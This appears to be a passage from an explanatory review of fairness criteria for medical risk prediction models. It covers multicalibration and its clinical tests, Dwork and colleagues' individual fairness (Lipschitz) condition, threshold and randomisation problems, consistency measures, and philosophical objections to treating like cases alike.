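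But hospital B had no blood test to distinguish these patients. The algorithm can correct their scores only if the hospital's records contain something else that distinguishes them, such as a symptom or a family history. Otherwise, no subgroup defined from the records would reveal an error, and a score of 0.2 for everyone at hospital B would satisfy multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If group membership is the only recorded fact, multicalibration adds nothing to ordinary calibration.

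Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, as far as the records can show. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can multicalibrate any model while raising its mean squared error by less than 6α, and that the model becomes more accurate if the corrections change its scores a lot. Equalising error rates across many subgroups reduces accuracy more. Kearns and colleagues tried to equalise false-positive rates across subgroups defined from 18 mostly racial attributes, in a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The model was wrong for about 12% of communities when they tolerated some unfairness and about 21% when they allowed none. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong for 30%.

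### Tests on patient records

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, carried out the largest clinical test. They used the records of Clalit, an Israeli health insurer and care provider, to examine two widely used models: the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk (1,021,041 patients), and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis (1,116,324 patients). They defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They measured calibration with a ratio that compares average predicted risk with observed risk and equals 1 when the two match.

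Both models looked good overall, with ratios of 1.01 and 0.99 after an adjustment to the local population. An earlier conference abstract of the work, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), reports how much the subgroups varied:

| | Cardiovascular risk | Fracture risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before: a fifth of subgroups had ratios below | 0.81 | 0.87 |
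| Before: a fifth of subgroups had ratios above | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| After: 20th percentile of subgroups | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| After: 80th percentile of subgroups | 1.07 | 1.03 |

In the full study, Barda and colleagues found that the correction reduced the variance of the ratios between subgroups by 98.8% for cardiovascular risk and 94.3% for fractures, without harming the models' ability to rank patients. They measured these improvements on the 30% of patients held out of the correction. But they left out subgroups of fewer than 5,000 people. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), a review, also notes that they did not test the corrected models on data from another institution.

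Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested whether such corrections still work in a different population. They used a weaker version of the method, which corrects each subgroup's average score without dividing the subgroup into score bands. They developed and corrected models on one population, then tested them on another. The populations differed in place and time in one experiment and because of migration in the other. On average, the correction reduced the subgroups' mean calibration error by 71.8% in the new population.

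Correcting a model for combinations of attributes can reduce errors that remain after correcting for each attribute separately. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to a general hospital in Boston and 22,222 to a children's hospital. They applied multicalibration to ethnicity and gender separately and to their combinations, over 100 random splits of the data. At the general hospital, the average calibration error across the combinations was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 after correcting single attributes and 0.065 after correcting combinations. At the children's hospital, the corresponding errors were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value throughout.

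The outcome in that study was whether doctors admitted the patient. At the general hospital, 39% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. Some of this difference may come from age or severity of illness, and some from unequal treatment. A model calibrated to past admissions reproduces both. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration addresses errors that arise when a model learns from data, not unfairness in the data.

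The algorithm can also work from published averages when individual patient records are unavailable. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) describes a team that had no such records for COVID-19 patients early in the pandemic. They adjusted a baseline model's scores until they matched the death rates that Chinese researchers had reported by age and sex. They had planned to do the same for patients with particular chronic diseases but decided against it because they doubted the quality of those figures.

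Other ways of helping badly served subgroups can do more harm than good. Carruthers and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 people in UK Biobank to predict a measure of long-term blood sugar, and used a second algorithm to sort people into 50 subgroups by overall similarity. The model's error varied more between these subgroups than between women and men, smokers and non-smokers, or richer and poorer people. When the researchers retrained the model with extra copies of data from the badly served subgroups, its error fell by about 0.03 in those subgroups but rose by about 0.08 for everyone else. Overall, the error rose by about 0.04, from 0.17.

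### Whether subgroup corrections undermine personalisation

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that both group criteria and multicalibration are unsuitable for personalised medicine. Their example is the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. They accept the evidence that models underdiagnose patients from under-served groups, but think it would make no sense to raise a patient's estimated probability of pneumonia just because the patient belongs to such a group. Personalised medicine is supposed to respond to what the X-ray shows about this patient, and adjusting scores by group would undermine that. They prefer individual fairness and propose an algorithm that learns from experts which patients are similar.

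This objection is convincing against adjustments that equalise error rates. A hospital can equalise them by setting a different threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves see serious flaws in this approach. Thresholds for combinations of groups with few patients would be unreliable, each added attribute would multiply the number of thresholds, and the hospital might have to deliberately make the model worse for some patients.

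Multicalibration, by contrast, changes scores to correct observed errors. Suppose that 30% of the Black women whom a model scored at 0.2 turn out to have pneumonia. Their scores were too low on average, and raising them to 0.3 makes the model more accurate. Subgroup membership only shows where the error lies. A developer who left the scores alone for the sake of personalisation would be giving these women estimates known to be too low.

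The underdiagnosis figures do not show that any scores need raising. In the example of groups P and Q, the model missed a larger share of cases in Q although every score was correct. Something similar may explain part of the X-ray results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked how many of the patients a model declared healthy were in fact ill. The share was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for younger patients than for older ones, which they attribute to differences in how common disease was. The models missed a larger share of the ill patients among the young, but a young patient declared healthy was more likely to be healthy. Raising all young patients' scores could make them less accurate. Multicalibration would raise the scores only if the outcomes showed that they were too low.

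Olson and colleagues' objection does apply to one feature of multicalibration, its use of the same correction for everyone in a set. Suppose hospital B, which has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients in each group, records a symptom that 80 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients have. The average risk is 0.26 among patients with the symptom and 0.14 among those without it, so the algorithm replaces the score of 0.2 with these. The model becomes more accurate overall, and 80 high-risk patients now get treatment. But the 20 high-risk patients without the symptom have their scores lowered from 0.2 to 0.14, further from their true risk of 0.3, and the 20 low-risk patients with the symptom now get treatment they would be better off without. Hardly any method of prediction can avoid such losses, since a more detailed model that used the same symptom would cause them too. Still,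 they show that correcting an error in a subgroup doesn't guarantee a better estimate for each of its members.

Correcting an error without knowing its cause is also risky. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a hospital that develops a model to predict cancer recurrence. A second hospital finds the model miscalibrated because its own pathologists examine tumours differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's methods, the original model will soon be more accurate there than a recalibrated one, so correcting it would be a mistake. In a real case, a prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because of how its developers had recorded family history. The trial behind the model asked every participant about it, whereas clinics tend to note only striking cases, which carry a higher risk. Swaminathan and colleagues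 want researchers to investigate the cause of miscalibration before recalibrating. That is feasible for one model at one hospital, but much harder for an algorithm that may make hundreds of corrections.

### When subgroups become too small

The more attributes developers combine, the closer a subgroup comes to describing one patient, and the fewer patients they have to check it with. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If a hospital has records of 100,000 patients, that leaves about 98 patients per combination on average. When 10% of 98 patients have a condition, the standard error of that rate is

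√(0.1 × 0.9 / 98) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The true risk could then easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the hospital can't tell whether these patients should be above or below it.

With so many small subgroups, some will look miscalibrated by chance. If a model gave the right score of 10% in all 1,024 combinations, about 50 of them would still have an observed rate more than 6 points away from it. Correcting those scores would make them worse. Developers who shift a subgroup's scores by the error they observe replace the true error with the random error of their estimate. In a subgroup of 98 patients, this improves accuracy on average only if the scores were originally off by more than about 3 points.

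The difficulty comes from the size of the subgroups more than from their number. The same ten attributes give 1,160 overlapping subgroups that involve no more than three attributes each, such as women over 60 with diabetes. Those that involve three contain 12,500 patients on average, and the standard error for a 10% rate is then below 0.3 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, provided that each contains at least a set share of the population. (Computing time is a separate obstacle. For very large collections, both they and Kearns and colleagues show that no known method can be sure of finding every violation quickly, although standard machine-learning methods often work in practice.)

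Researchers therefore set a minimum size, and patients in smaller subgroups are not covered by the guarantee. At Barda and colleagues' minimum of 5,000 people, a 10% rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Lett and colleagues corrected sets as small as 0.1% of their data, or about 80 visits in half of the general hospital's records. An admission rate of 30% among 80 visits has a standard error of about 5 points, five times their tolerance of 1 point. The smallest combination they report for that hospital, American Indian or Alaska Native men, had an average calibration error of 0.097 after correction (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.159).

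More data help only to a limited extent. To reduce the standard error of an estimated 10% risk to 1 percentage point, a hospital would need 900 patients in each combination, or about 920,000 patients for ten yes-or-no attributes. Each further such attribute doubles that number. Twenty attributes make more than a million combinations, so with 100,000 patients at least nine out of ten combinations would contain no patients.

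## Treating similar patients similarly as a formal requirement

Individual fairness avoids the problem of shrinking subgroups because it compares patients two at a time. Testing whether a clinic treats similar patients similarly requires specifying how similar two patients are and how much their treatment may differ. Dwork and colleagues proposed a mathematical form for this requirement in the paper where they described the three ways of abusing statistical parity, and most later work builds on that form.

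### The condition and the linear program

The similarity metric d gives each pair of patients x and y a non-negative distance d(x, y), with d(x, y) = d(y, x). Two different patients can be at distance 0 if they do not differ in any way that matters to the task. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the metric, and want it to be public and open to revision. Choosing a good metric for patients is a separate, difficult problem, so the examples here use the difference in true risk.

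A decision rule M assigns each patient x a set of probabilities, Mx, one for each possible treatment. For example, Mx might be a 70% chance of a heart scan and a 30% chance of none. An ordinary rule, which either gives a patient the scan or doesn't, is a special case with probabilities of 1 and 0.

The distance D measures how far apart two patients' treatments are. The simplest version is the total variation distance:

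D(Mx, My) = ½ × Σ |Mx(a) − My(a)|, summed over every treatment a

With only two options, this is the difference between the patients' chances of treatment. If one patient has a 70% chance of a scan and another has a 60% chance, D is 0.1. The Lipschitz condition is then

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of patients x and y

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. In this setting, the requirement is that two patients' treatment differ by no more than the patients themselves do.

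Some rule always satisfies the condition, since a clinic can treat everyone the same. To choose among the rules that satisfy it, Dwork and colleagues add a loss L(x, a), the cost of giving treatment a to patient x, and look for the rule that

- minimises the average of Σ Mx(a) × L(x, a) over all patients
- while keeping D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with many constraints. There are many here because the constraints apply to pairs of patients, and 800 patients form 319,600 pairs. The clinic sets its goal through L, separately from whoever sets d and so decides which patients are alike.

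A small example shows how the program works and why the scale of d matters. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a true risk of 0.3 and half have 0.1, and the treatment threshold is 0.25, which implies a benefit three times the harm. If the harm counts as 1, the expected net benefit of treating a patient with risk p is 4p − 1, which is 0.2 for a high-risk patient and −0.6 for a low-risk patient. Without the fairness condition, the clinic would treat every high-risk patient and no low-risk patient. But if d is the plain difference in risk, the two groups' chances of treatment can differ by at most 0.2. The optimal solution is then to treat each high-risk patient with a probability of 20% and never treat the low-risk patients.

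That is too strict. Dwork and colleagues point out that, with total variation distance, d should be close to 0 for similar people and close to 1 for very dissimilar ones. Multiplying the difference in risk by 5 puts the two kinds of patient at distance 1, and the program then treats all the high-risk patients and none of the others. Later papers often write this multiplier into the condition as a constant, as *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) does. Someone has to choose the constant, and the choice determines how much protection the condition gives.

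Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D based on ratios, in which d limits how many times more likely one patient may be to receive treatment than another. At d = 0.1, the limit is e^0.1, or about 1.11. This version never allows a rule to treat one patient for certain and refuse another, however dissimilar they are, because the second patient's probability of treatment would be zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

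### The condition at the two hospitals

In the two-hospital example, a high-risk patient at hospital A and one at hospital B have the same true risk, so d is 0. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so the condition allows no difference between them, whatever the multiplier. But their scores are 0.3 and 0.2, a difference of 0.1, and their chances of treatment differ by 1, because the patient at A is always treated and the patient at B never is.

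To detect the violation, an auditor has to know which of hospital B's patients are high-risk, information that the hospital's model lacks. Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor can use the condition to check a rule even when d depends on data that were unavailable to the rule. For instance, someone could later run the missing blood test on stored samples from hospital B.

Repairing the fault is harder. Hospital B can't distinguish its patients, so it has to give them all the same chance of treatment. The condition also requires high-risk patients to have the same chance at both hospitals, and likewise low-risk patients. All 800 patients therefore end up with the same chance. Their average risk is 0.2, below the threshold, so the best rule that satisfies the condition is to treat nobody. Hospital A's high-risk patients lose a treatment they could expect to benefit from, and nobody at hospital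 B gains. Buying the blood test for hospital B would also satisfy the condition and would help its patients, but that option is outside the linear program, which takes the available information as fixed.

### When individual fairness brings statistical parity

The condition limits how differently a rule can treat two groups, even though it does not refer to groups. The limit depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least movement needed to turn one group's mix of patients into the other's. Movement is measured as the share of patients moved times the distance they move.

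In the example of groups P and Q, half of P and a quarter of Q have a risk of 0.3, and everyone else has a risk of 0.1. Turning P's mix into Q's requires moving a quarter of P's patients from 0.3 to 0.1. If d is the difference in risk, the Earthmover distance is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. The average scores, 0.20 in P and 0.15 in Q, also differ by 0.05.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, under total variation distance, the gap between two groups' average chances of treatment cannot exceed the Earthmover distance between the groups. Pairing each patient in P with a patient in Q, matching risks as far as possible, shows why. Three quarters of the pairs have equal risks, so their chances must be equal. In the remaining quarter, the chances can differ by at most 0.2, so the average difference is at most 0.05. They also prove that, if no distance exceeds 1, some rule that satisfies the condition produces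 a gap equal to the limit. For the decision to treat, the relevant metric is the one multiplied by 5. It gives an Earthmover distance of 0.25, which equals the gap between the 50% of P and the 25% of Q who get treatment.

If two groups have the same mix of risks, the Earthmover distance is 0 and individual fairness guarantees statistical parity. If they differ, parity and individual fairness can conflict. In P and Q, the condition requires equal chances for patients with equal risks, whichever group they belong to. Let h be the chance for high-risk patients and l the chance for low-risk patients. Parity then requires

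0.5h + 0.5l = 0.25h + 0.75l

which holds only if h = l. A clinic that insisted on both requirements would have to ignore risk entirely.

For cases where society wants parity anyway, Dwork and colleagues propose relaxing the condition between groups and keeping it within each group. Their method first matches each member of one group to members of the other. It chooses the matches that minimise total distance while covering the second group evenly and giving similar members of the first group similar matches. It then solves the linear program for the second group only, and gives each member of the first group the treatment of their matches.

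With the rescaled metric, the method matches every high-risk patient in Q to a high-risk patient in P. It matches each low-risk patient in Q to a high-risk patient in P with a probability of one third, and to a low-risk patient otherwise. If the clinic treats P according to risk, it treats half of each group, which in Q means all 100 high-risk patients and about 100 of the 300 low-risk ones. The matching protects patients better than a simple quota, because the clinic can't fill Q's places with low-risk patients while passing over high-risk ones.

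The result is still medically poor, because net benefit in Q falls from 0.017 to −0.033. This exactly cancels P's gain of 0.033, so treating nobody would do as well. The proposal is better suited to goods that every candidate wants, such as the loan offers in Dwork and colleagues' example, than to treatments that harm people who don't need them. As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the metric d so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. This makes sense if the original metric doesn't reflect potential that people had no chance to develop.

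### Scores on either side of a threshold

Suppose two patients have true risks of 0.249 and 0.251, and an accurate model gives them those scores. The scores differ by 0.002, as do the true risks, so the scores satisfy the condition. But at a threshold of 0.25, only the second patient gets treatment. If treatment counts as 1 and no treatment as 0, the decisions differ by 1, while the condition allows a difference of only 0.01 even with the multiplier of 5.

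Moving the threshold would only move the problem to other patients. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that when patients vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition treat everyone or treat no one. Any other rule has a boundary with arbitrarily similar patients on either side. A calculator with 64 possible scores does leave gaps, but a yes-or-no rule could place its threshold in one only if d counted the patients on either side as wholly dissimilar.

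Dwork and colleagues prove that if M satisfies the condition, any further processing of its outcomes satisfies it too. The theorem doesn't cover applying a threshold to M's probabilities, because it concerns only processing of the outcome that M draws for a patient. Suppose M puts the two patients on a list for a specialist clinic with probabilities of 0.249 and 0.251, and the clinic then treats everyone on its list. The patients' chances of treatment still differ by only 0.002, as the theorem guarantees. A threshold applied to the probabilities themselves instead turns 0.249 into 0 and 0.251 into 1.

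M also fails the condition if the score itself is the outcome. M then gives one patient the outcome "0.249" and the other "0.251", each with certainty. Total variation distance treats these as different outcomes however close the numbers are, so D is 1 before anyone applies a threshold.

The formal remedy is to randomise treatment. A clinic could raise the chance of treatment steadily from 0% at a risk of 0.15 to 100% at a risk of 0.35. The two patients would then have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%, a difference within the limit set by the multiplier of 5. But at hospital A, patients with a risk of 0.3 would have only a 75% chance, so about 25 of the 100 in each group would miss a treatment they could expect to benefit from. Their doctors would have to tell them that this was decided by chance. A lottery may be acceptable for scarce organs, but it is hard to defend when the clinic could treat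 everyone who would benefit.

A lottery can also treat similar patients very differently in practice. If each patient has a separate draw, two patients who each have a 50% chance of treatment will be treated differently half the time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that the same person may get different answers on different occasions. They study how to replace a randomised rule with a fixed one drawn at random. The simplest way is to draw a single cut-off between 0% and 100% and apply it to everyone's chance of treatment. Two patients with chances of 49.5% and 50.5% are then treated differently only if the cut-off falls between them, which happens 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that no method preserves fairness better.

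If the clinic draws a single cut-off and most patients have chances near 50%, it will treat nearly all of them or nearly none. Wu and colleagues therefore devised a compromise that gives similar patients similar cut-offs, which makes the number treated more predictable but the decisions slightly less fair. They also prove that drawing from any finite set of fixed rules leaves some unfairness, unless every rule treats everyone the same. The guarantee applies only before the draw. Once the clinic has its cut-off, it is using an ordinary threshold, with patients just above and just below it. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) address a related problem in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, adjusting thresholds to meet a group criterion while trying to preserve individual fairness.

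The jump is arguably tolerable in medicine because patients close to the threshold can expect almost the same from treatment as from no treatment. The expected net benefit of treatment is −0.004 for the patient at 0.249 and 0.004 for the patient at 0.251. If D compared the expected net benefit of patients' care instead of the care itself, the threshold would break no reasonable limit. This defence works only if the scores are accurate and the threshold reflects the patient's own benefits and harms. It fails when a threshold rations something valuable, because the last person to get an intensive-care bed may gain far more than the next person in line, who does not get one.

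### Comparing a patient with the nearest neighbours

Checking every pair is laborious, so researchers often use a summary. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced a consistency index that compares each person's prediction with those of the k most similar people. Castelnovo and colleagues write it as

consistency = 1 − average over patients of |ŷ − mean ŷ of the patient's k nearest neighbours|

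Here ŷ is the decision or prediction for a patient. The index is 1 if everyone's prediction matches the average of their neighbours'.

Zemel and colleagues tested a method for treating similar people similarly on three datasets, one of which covered 147,473 patients. The task for that dataset was to predict whether a patient would spend any time in hospital in a given year, and the groups were people over 65 and everyone else. The method describes each patient by resemblance to a set of learned prototypes, chosen to retain as much information as possible about the patient except their group. On all three datasets, it gave similar people more consistent predictions than three other methods did.

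The index depends on who counts as a neighbour. At the two hospitals, suppose a patient's neighbours are patients with the same true risk, half of them from each hospital. Each high-risk patient's treatment then differs by 0.5 from the average for their neighbours, each low-risk patient's treatment equals that average, and the index is 0.75. Now suppose an auditor finds neighbours from the recorded data, in which only hospital A's patients have a blood test result. Each patient's neighbours may then all come from that patient's own hospital, in which case the index is 1. Castelnovo and colleagues similarly note that if all of a man's nearest neighbours are men, the index can be 1 even though the model uses sex directly.

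Averaging can also conceal differences. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the index for its simplicity but repeats a warning by Waller and colleagues that it can obscure unfairness to individuals. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) show how this can happen with a measure of the gap between each person's prediction and a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions, in which closer neighbours count more. If the Lipschitz condition holds among neighbours, this gap has to be small, but a small gap does not guarantee that the condition holds. For example, a patient with a prediction of 0.2 and two equally close neighbours with predictions of 0.1 and 0.3 has a gap of 0, although the patient's prediction differs from each neighbour's by 0.1.

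The measure has two other weaknesses that matter for unusual patients. Someone with no neighbours automatically gets a gap of 0, so Zhao and Ng advise reporting how many people had at least one neighbour. A person's gap can also change when the comparison population changes, even if their prediction stays the same.

Zhao and Ng also trained models with a penalty for large gaps. On census data about income, the most accurate method they compared left 50% of people with a gap above 0.005. Their method reduced this to 18%, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for people above and below the income cut-off, fell from 76.7% to 73.7%. They also tested two mortality datasets, with 7,874 and 481 people, and the results for the smaller one were less clear. On the classification data, they compared their measure, which uses probabilities, with an index based on yes-or-no predictions.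 The two often differed in which individuals they identified as treated inconsistently, and on data about reoffending they were frequently almost unrelated. An auditor who looks at probabilities may therefore identify different patients from one who looks at yes-or-no predictions.

### Never preferring the weaker claim

The Lipschitz condition limits how much treatment can differ but not in which direction. With the plain difference in risk as d, a clinic could give patients with a risk of 0.1 a 20% chance of treatment and patients with a risk of 0.3 no chance at all. Merit-based fairness rules this out. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, define it for choices between candidates such as loan applicants:

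the chance of choosing x may exceed the chance of choosing y only if x has greater merit than y

Merit here means the expected value of choosing someone. In medicine, the natural equivalent is the expected benefit of treatment, which rises with risk if the benefits and harms are the same for everyone. Candidates with equal merit must have equal chances of being chosen, so the two hospitals violate this requirement as well. A threshold applied to true risks satisfies it, because the patient at 0.251 has slightly more merit than the patient at 0.249. Merit-based fairness avoids the threshold problem, but it allows a tiny difference in merit to justify any difference in treatment.

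The requirement slows a decision-maker that is still learning which candidates are best. Once merit is known, it does not worsen decisions, since choosing the best candidate is always fair. Joseph and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly chooses among k options and observes the result only for the one it chose. A fair learner has to give options equal chances until there is enough data to tell which is better, whereas an ordinary learner can start to favour whichever looks best. The time needed to do reasonably well therefore grows with the cube of k for a fair learner, but only in proportion to k for an ordinary one. Going from five options to ten multiplies that time by roughly eight instead of two.

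Fair learning remains practical when merit is a weighted sum of a candidate's characteristics, but when merit depends on an unknown combination of characteristics that must all be present, the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), shows that a learning algorithm can meet the requirement without using anyone's group membership, by preferring one person to another only when the first is certain to have greater merit.

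### What counts as evidence of unfairness

Ben-David and colleagues argue that all such requirements have something in common, which is that fairness always involves comparison. A university that rejects a good applicant may have made a mistake, and the applicant's later success elsewhere doesn't prove that the rejection was unfair. The applicant has a stronger complaint of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. Likewise, a missed diagnosis is an error however other patients were treated, and it becomes a question of fairness only when someone compares the patient's care with theirs.

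They then propose a test to separate individual from group criteria. Any violation of an individual criterion should be provable from a small set of people, regardless of who else is in the data. Two patients are enough for the Lipschitz condition. The high-risk patients at hospitals A and B still prove a violation however many others an auditor adds. Statistical parity fails the test because no list of patients proves a violation by itself. If a clinic treats 10 of 20 women and 5 of 20 men, adding ten treated men to the records makes the rates equal.

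Ben-David and colleagues also want a criterion to identify who is worse treated, which the Lipschitz condition doesn't do. They classify the main criteria as follows:

| Criterion | People needed to prove a violation | Depends on actual outcomes | Identifies who is worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | 2 | No | No |
| Merit-based fairness | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Up to the number of predictors plus 2 | No | Yes |
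| Statistical parity | No fixed number | No | No |
| Equalised odds | No fixed number | Yes | No |
| Equal sensitivity | No fixed number | Yes | Yes |

They propose convexity, meaning that if several people get a benefit, anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs should get it too. With six predictors, it takes at most eight people to demonstrate any violation. Convexity suits measurements for which risk steadily rises or steadily falls as the value increases. It would not suit blood potassium, which can need treatment when it is very low or very high but not in between.

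It is also harder in medicine than in university admissions to tell which person was treated worse. If one feverish child gets a catheter and a similar child doesn't, either family might feel wronged. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by letting each person rank the possible outcomes differently.

The number of people with a complaint can be very different from the number of decisions that need to change. Suppose a clinic has 100 similar patients who all want a treatment, and it treats one. Each of the other 99 can complain that a similar patient was treated. Yet the clinic could satisfy the Lipschitz condition by changing one decision, the one to treat that patient. Ben-David and colleagues observe that this leaves one person worse off and nobody better off, which is levelling down again, but without any groups.

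Patients would also struggle to obtain the evidence. A rejected applicant may know a friend's grades, but medical records are confidential, so a high-risk patient at hospital B cannot know that someone with the same risk is getting treatment at hospital A.

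## Whether treating like patients alike is enough for fairness

Some patients might have good reason to call their care unfair even if similar patients always received similar care. Dwork and colleagues define fairness as treating similar people similarly, and many later researchers have used this definition. Philosophers and lawyers have long disputed an older version of the idea.

### Aristotle's principle

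The principle of treating like cases alike goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Politics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that Aristotle recognised two kinds of equality. Numerical equality gives everyone the same amount of something. Proportional equality gives people amounts in proportion to what they are due, so someone with twice the claim gets twice as much. Numerical equality is unjust unless people's claims are equal. For example, giving every diabetic patient the same dose of insulin would achieve numerical equality but harm many of them.

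Proportional equality rules out both treating like people differently and treating unlike people the same. The Lipschitz condition rules out only the first. It limits how much two patients' treatment can differ but sets no minimum difference, so a clinic that treats everyone identically always satisfies it.

### Treatment that is equally bad for everyone

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that similar treatment cannot define fairness, because a decision can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. One of Fleisher's examples is an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same answer, yet those who could have succeeded at university can rightly complain. Another is a tool for predicting reoffending that still gives similar people similar scores after its makers raise everyone's score by the same large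 amount for no reason. Anyone can produce more examples by taking a fair system and adding an arbitrary change that applies equally to all and leaves each person worse off.

Suppose a programming error added 10 percentage points to every score from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. At the common threshold of 10%, every woman would qualify for advanced surgery, including women whose tumours were almost certainly benign. The Lipschitz condition would still hold under any similarity metric, because every woman would get the same treatment.

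A model that gives every patient the average risk is a less obvious case. In the two-hospital example, all 800 patients would score 0.2 and nobody would get treatment, including the 400 who could expect to benefit from it. This model would also pass the usual group checks, because the share treated, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate would be zero in both groups, and the scores would be calibrated. So the example counts just as much against using those group criteria as definitions of fairness, and Fleisher accepts that there are counterexamples to them too.

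Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar result by asking what a group criterion would require if it had to hold for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Equalised odds would then require all patients with the condition to get the same score, and likewise all patients without it. This is a version of treating like cases alike, where patients are alike if they have the same outcome. But a model could meet this requirement by giving a score of 0.1 to every ill patient and 0.9 to every healthy one. Stewart concludes that the ideal sounds attractive but is missing something.

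### Whether such cases are unfair or only bad

A defender of individual fairness can reply that these decisions are bad, or even unjust, without being unfair. The reply relies on a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes. What a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes does not. Some people, including Ben-David and colleagues, use the word "fairness" only for complaints about cases of the first kind.

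Fleisher gives four answers to this reply. First, in John Rawls's influential theory, justice is fairness, so the two may be inseparable. Second, on many accounts, fairness requires treatment that nobody could reasonably reject, and anyone could reasonably reject an arbitrary increase in their risk score. Third, if a rejected applicant called the universal rejection unfair, we would not be tempted to correct their choice of word. Fourth, if the reply were right, individual fairness would permit plainly wrong decisions, and people who want to make algorithms more ethical would have less reason to care about it.

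The appeals to Rawls and to reasonable rejection depend on contested theories, and someone who thinks treating like patients alike is enough may not share Fleisher's sense of how people use the word "fair". The last answer is harder to reject, because even if the decision is called fair, the patient is still left with a decision that can't be defended.

The reply is also weak on its own comparative terms. Under the average-risk model, a patient with a risk of 0.3 gets the same care as one with a risk of 0.1. The higher-risk patient can complain that the clinic ignored a difference that mattered, and Aristotle's proportional equality supports this kind of comparative complaint. The reply works better when all the patients have the same risk. If a clinic had only 100 patients, all with a risk of 0.3, and mistakenly refused treatment to all of them, none would have done worse than any other,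 and "mistake" might be a better word than "unfair".

One could try to repair the definition by adding the missing floor. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, formulates it as an inverse Lipschitz condition:

D(Mx, My) ≥ d(x, y), for every pair of patients x and y

Together with the original condition, this requires the difference in treatment to equal the difference between the patients. The average-risk model would fail because it gives every patient the same score. But suppose D is the difference between two patients' scores and d is the difference between their true risks. Adding 0.1 to all of an accurate model's scores leaves these differences unchanged, so both conditions still hold. Finding that error requires comparing the scores with the patients' outcomes, as a calibration check does.

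The minimum requirement is itself also open to objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness gives the example of airport screening, where everyone's bags are scanned even though passengers pose different risks. People tend to regard this as fair because it singles nobody out. A hospital might test every new patient for an infection for the same reason, even if it could predict who was likely to carry it.

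Fleisher concludes that treating similar people alike is at best a necessary condition of fairness. On this view, a clear violation is evidence of unfairness, and compliance is evidence of fairness, but other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can override the evidence from compliance.

### Which differences should count

The other main objection is that the principle is empty. Any two patients are alike in some respects and different in others, so someone has to decide which respects matter before applying the principle. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, writes that without such a criterion the maxim is little more than a tautology. Fleisher adds that the criterion is itself a judgement about fairness, because it settles which differences a decision-maker may fairly take into account. If so, defining fairness as similar treatment is circular, because one must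 already know a good deal about what is fair to use the definition.

Fleisher illustrates this with two universities. At one, an admissions algorithm learns from past decisions to prefer White applicants. The preference makes its predictions of student success more accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. At the other, the algorithm learns from an affirmative action policy that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. A White applicant with 1400 points might then count as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. Each algorithm could satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a suitably constructed similarity metric. Most people, including many who oppose affirmative action, would judge the two algorithms very differently, but the idea of similarity does not explain why.

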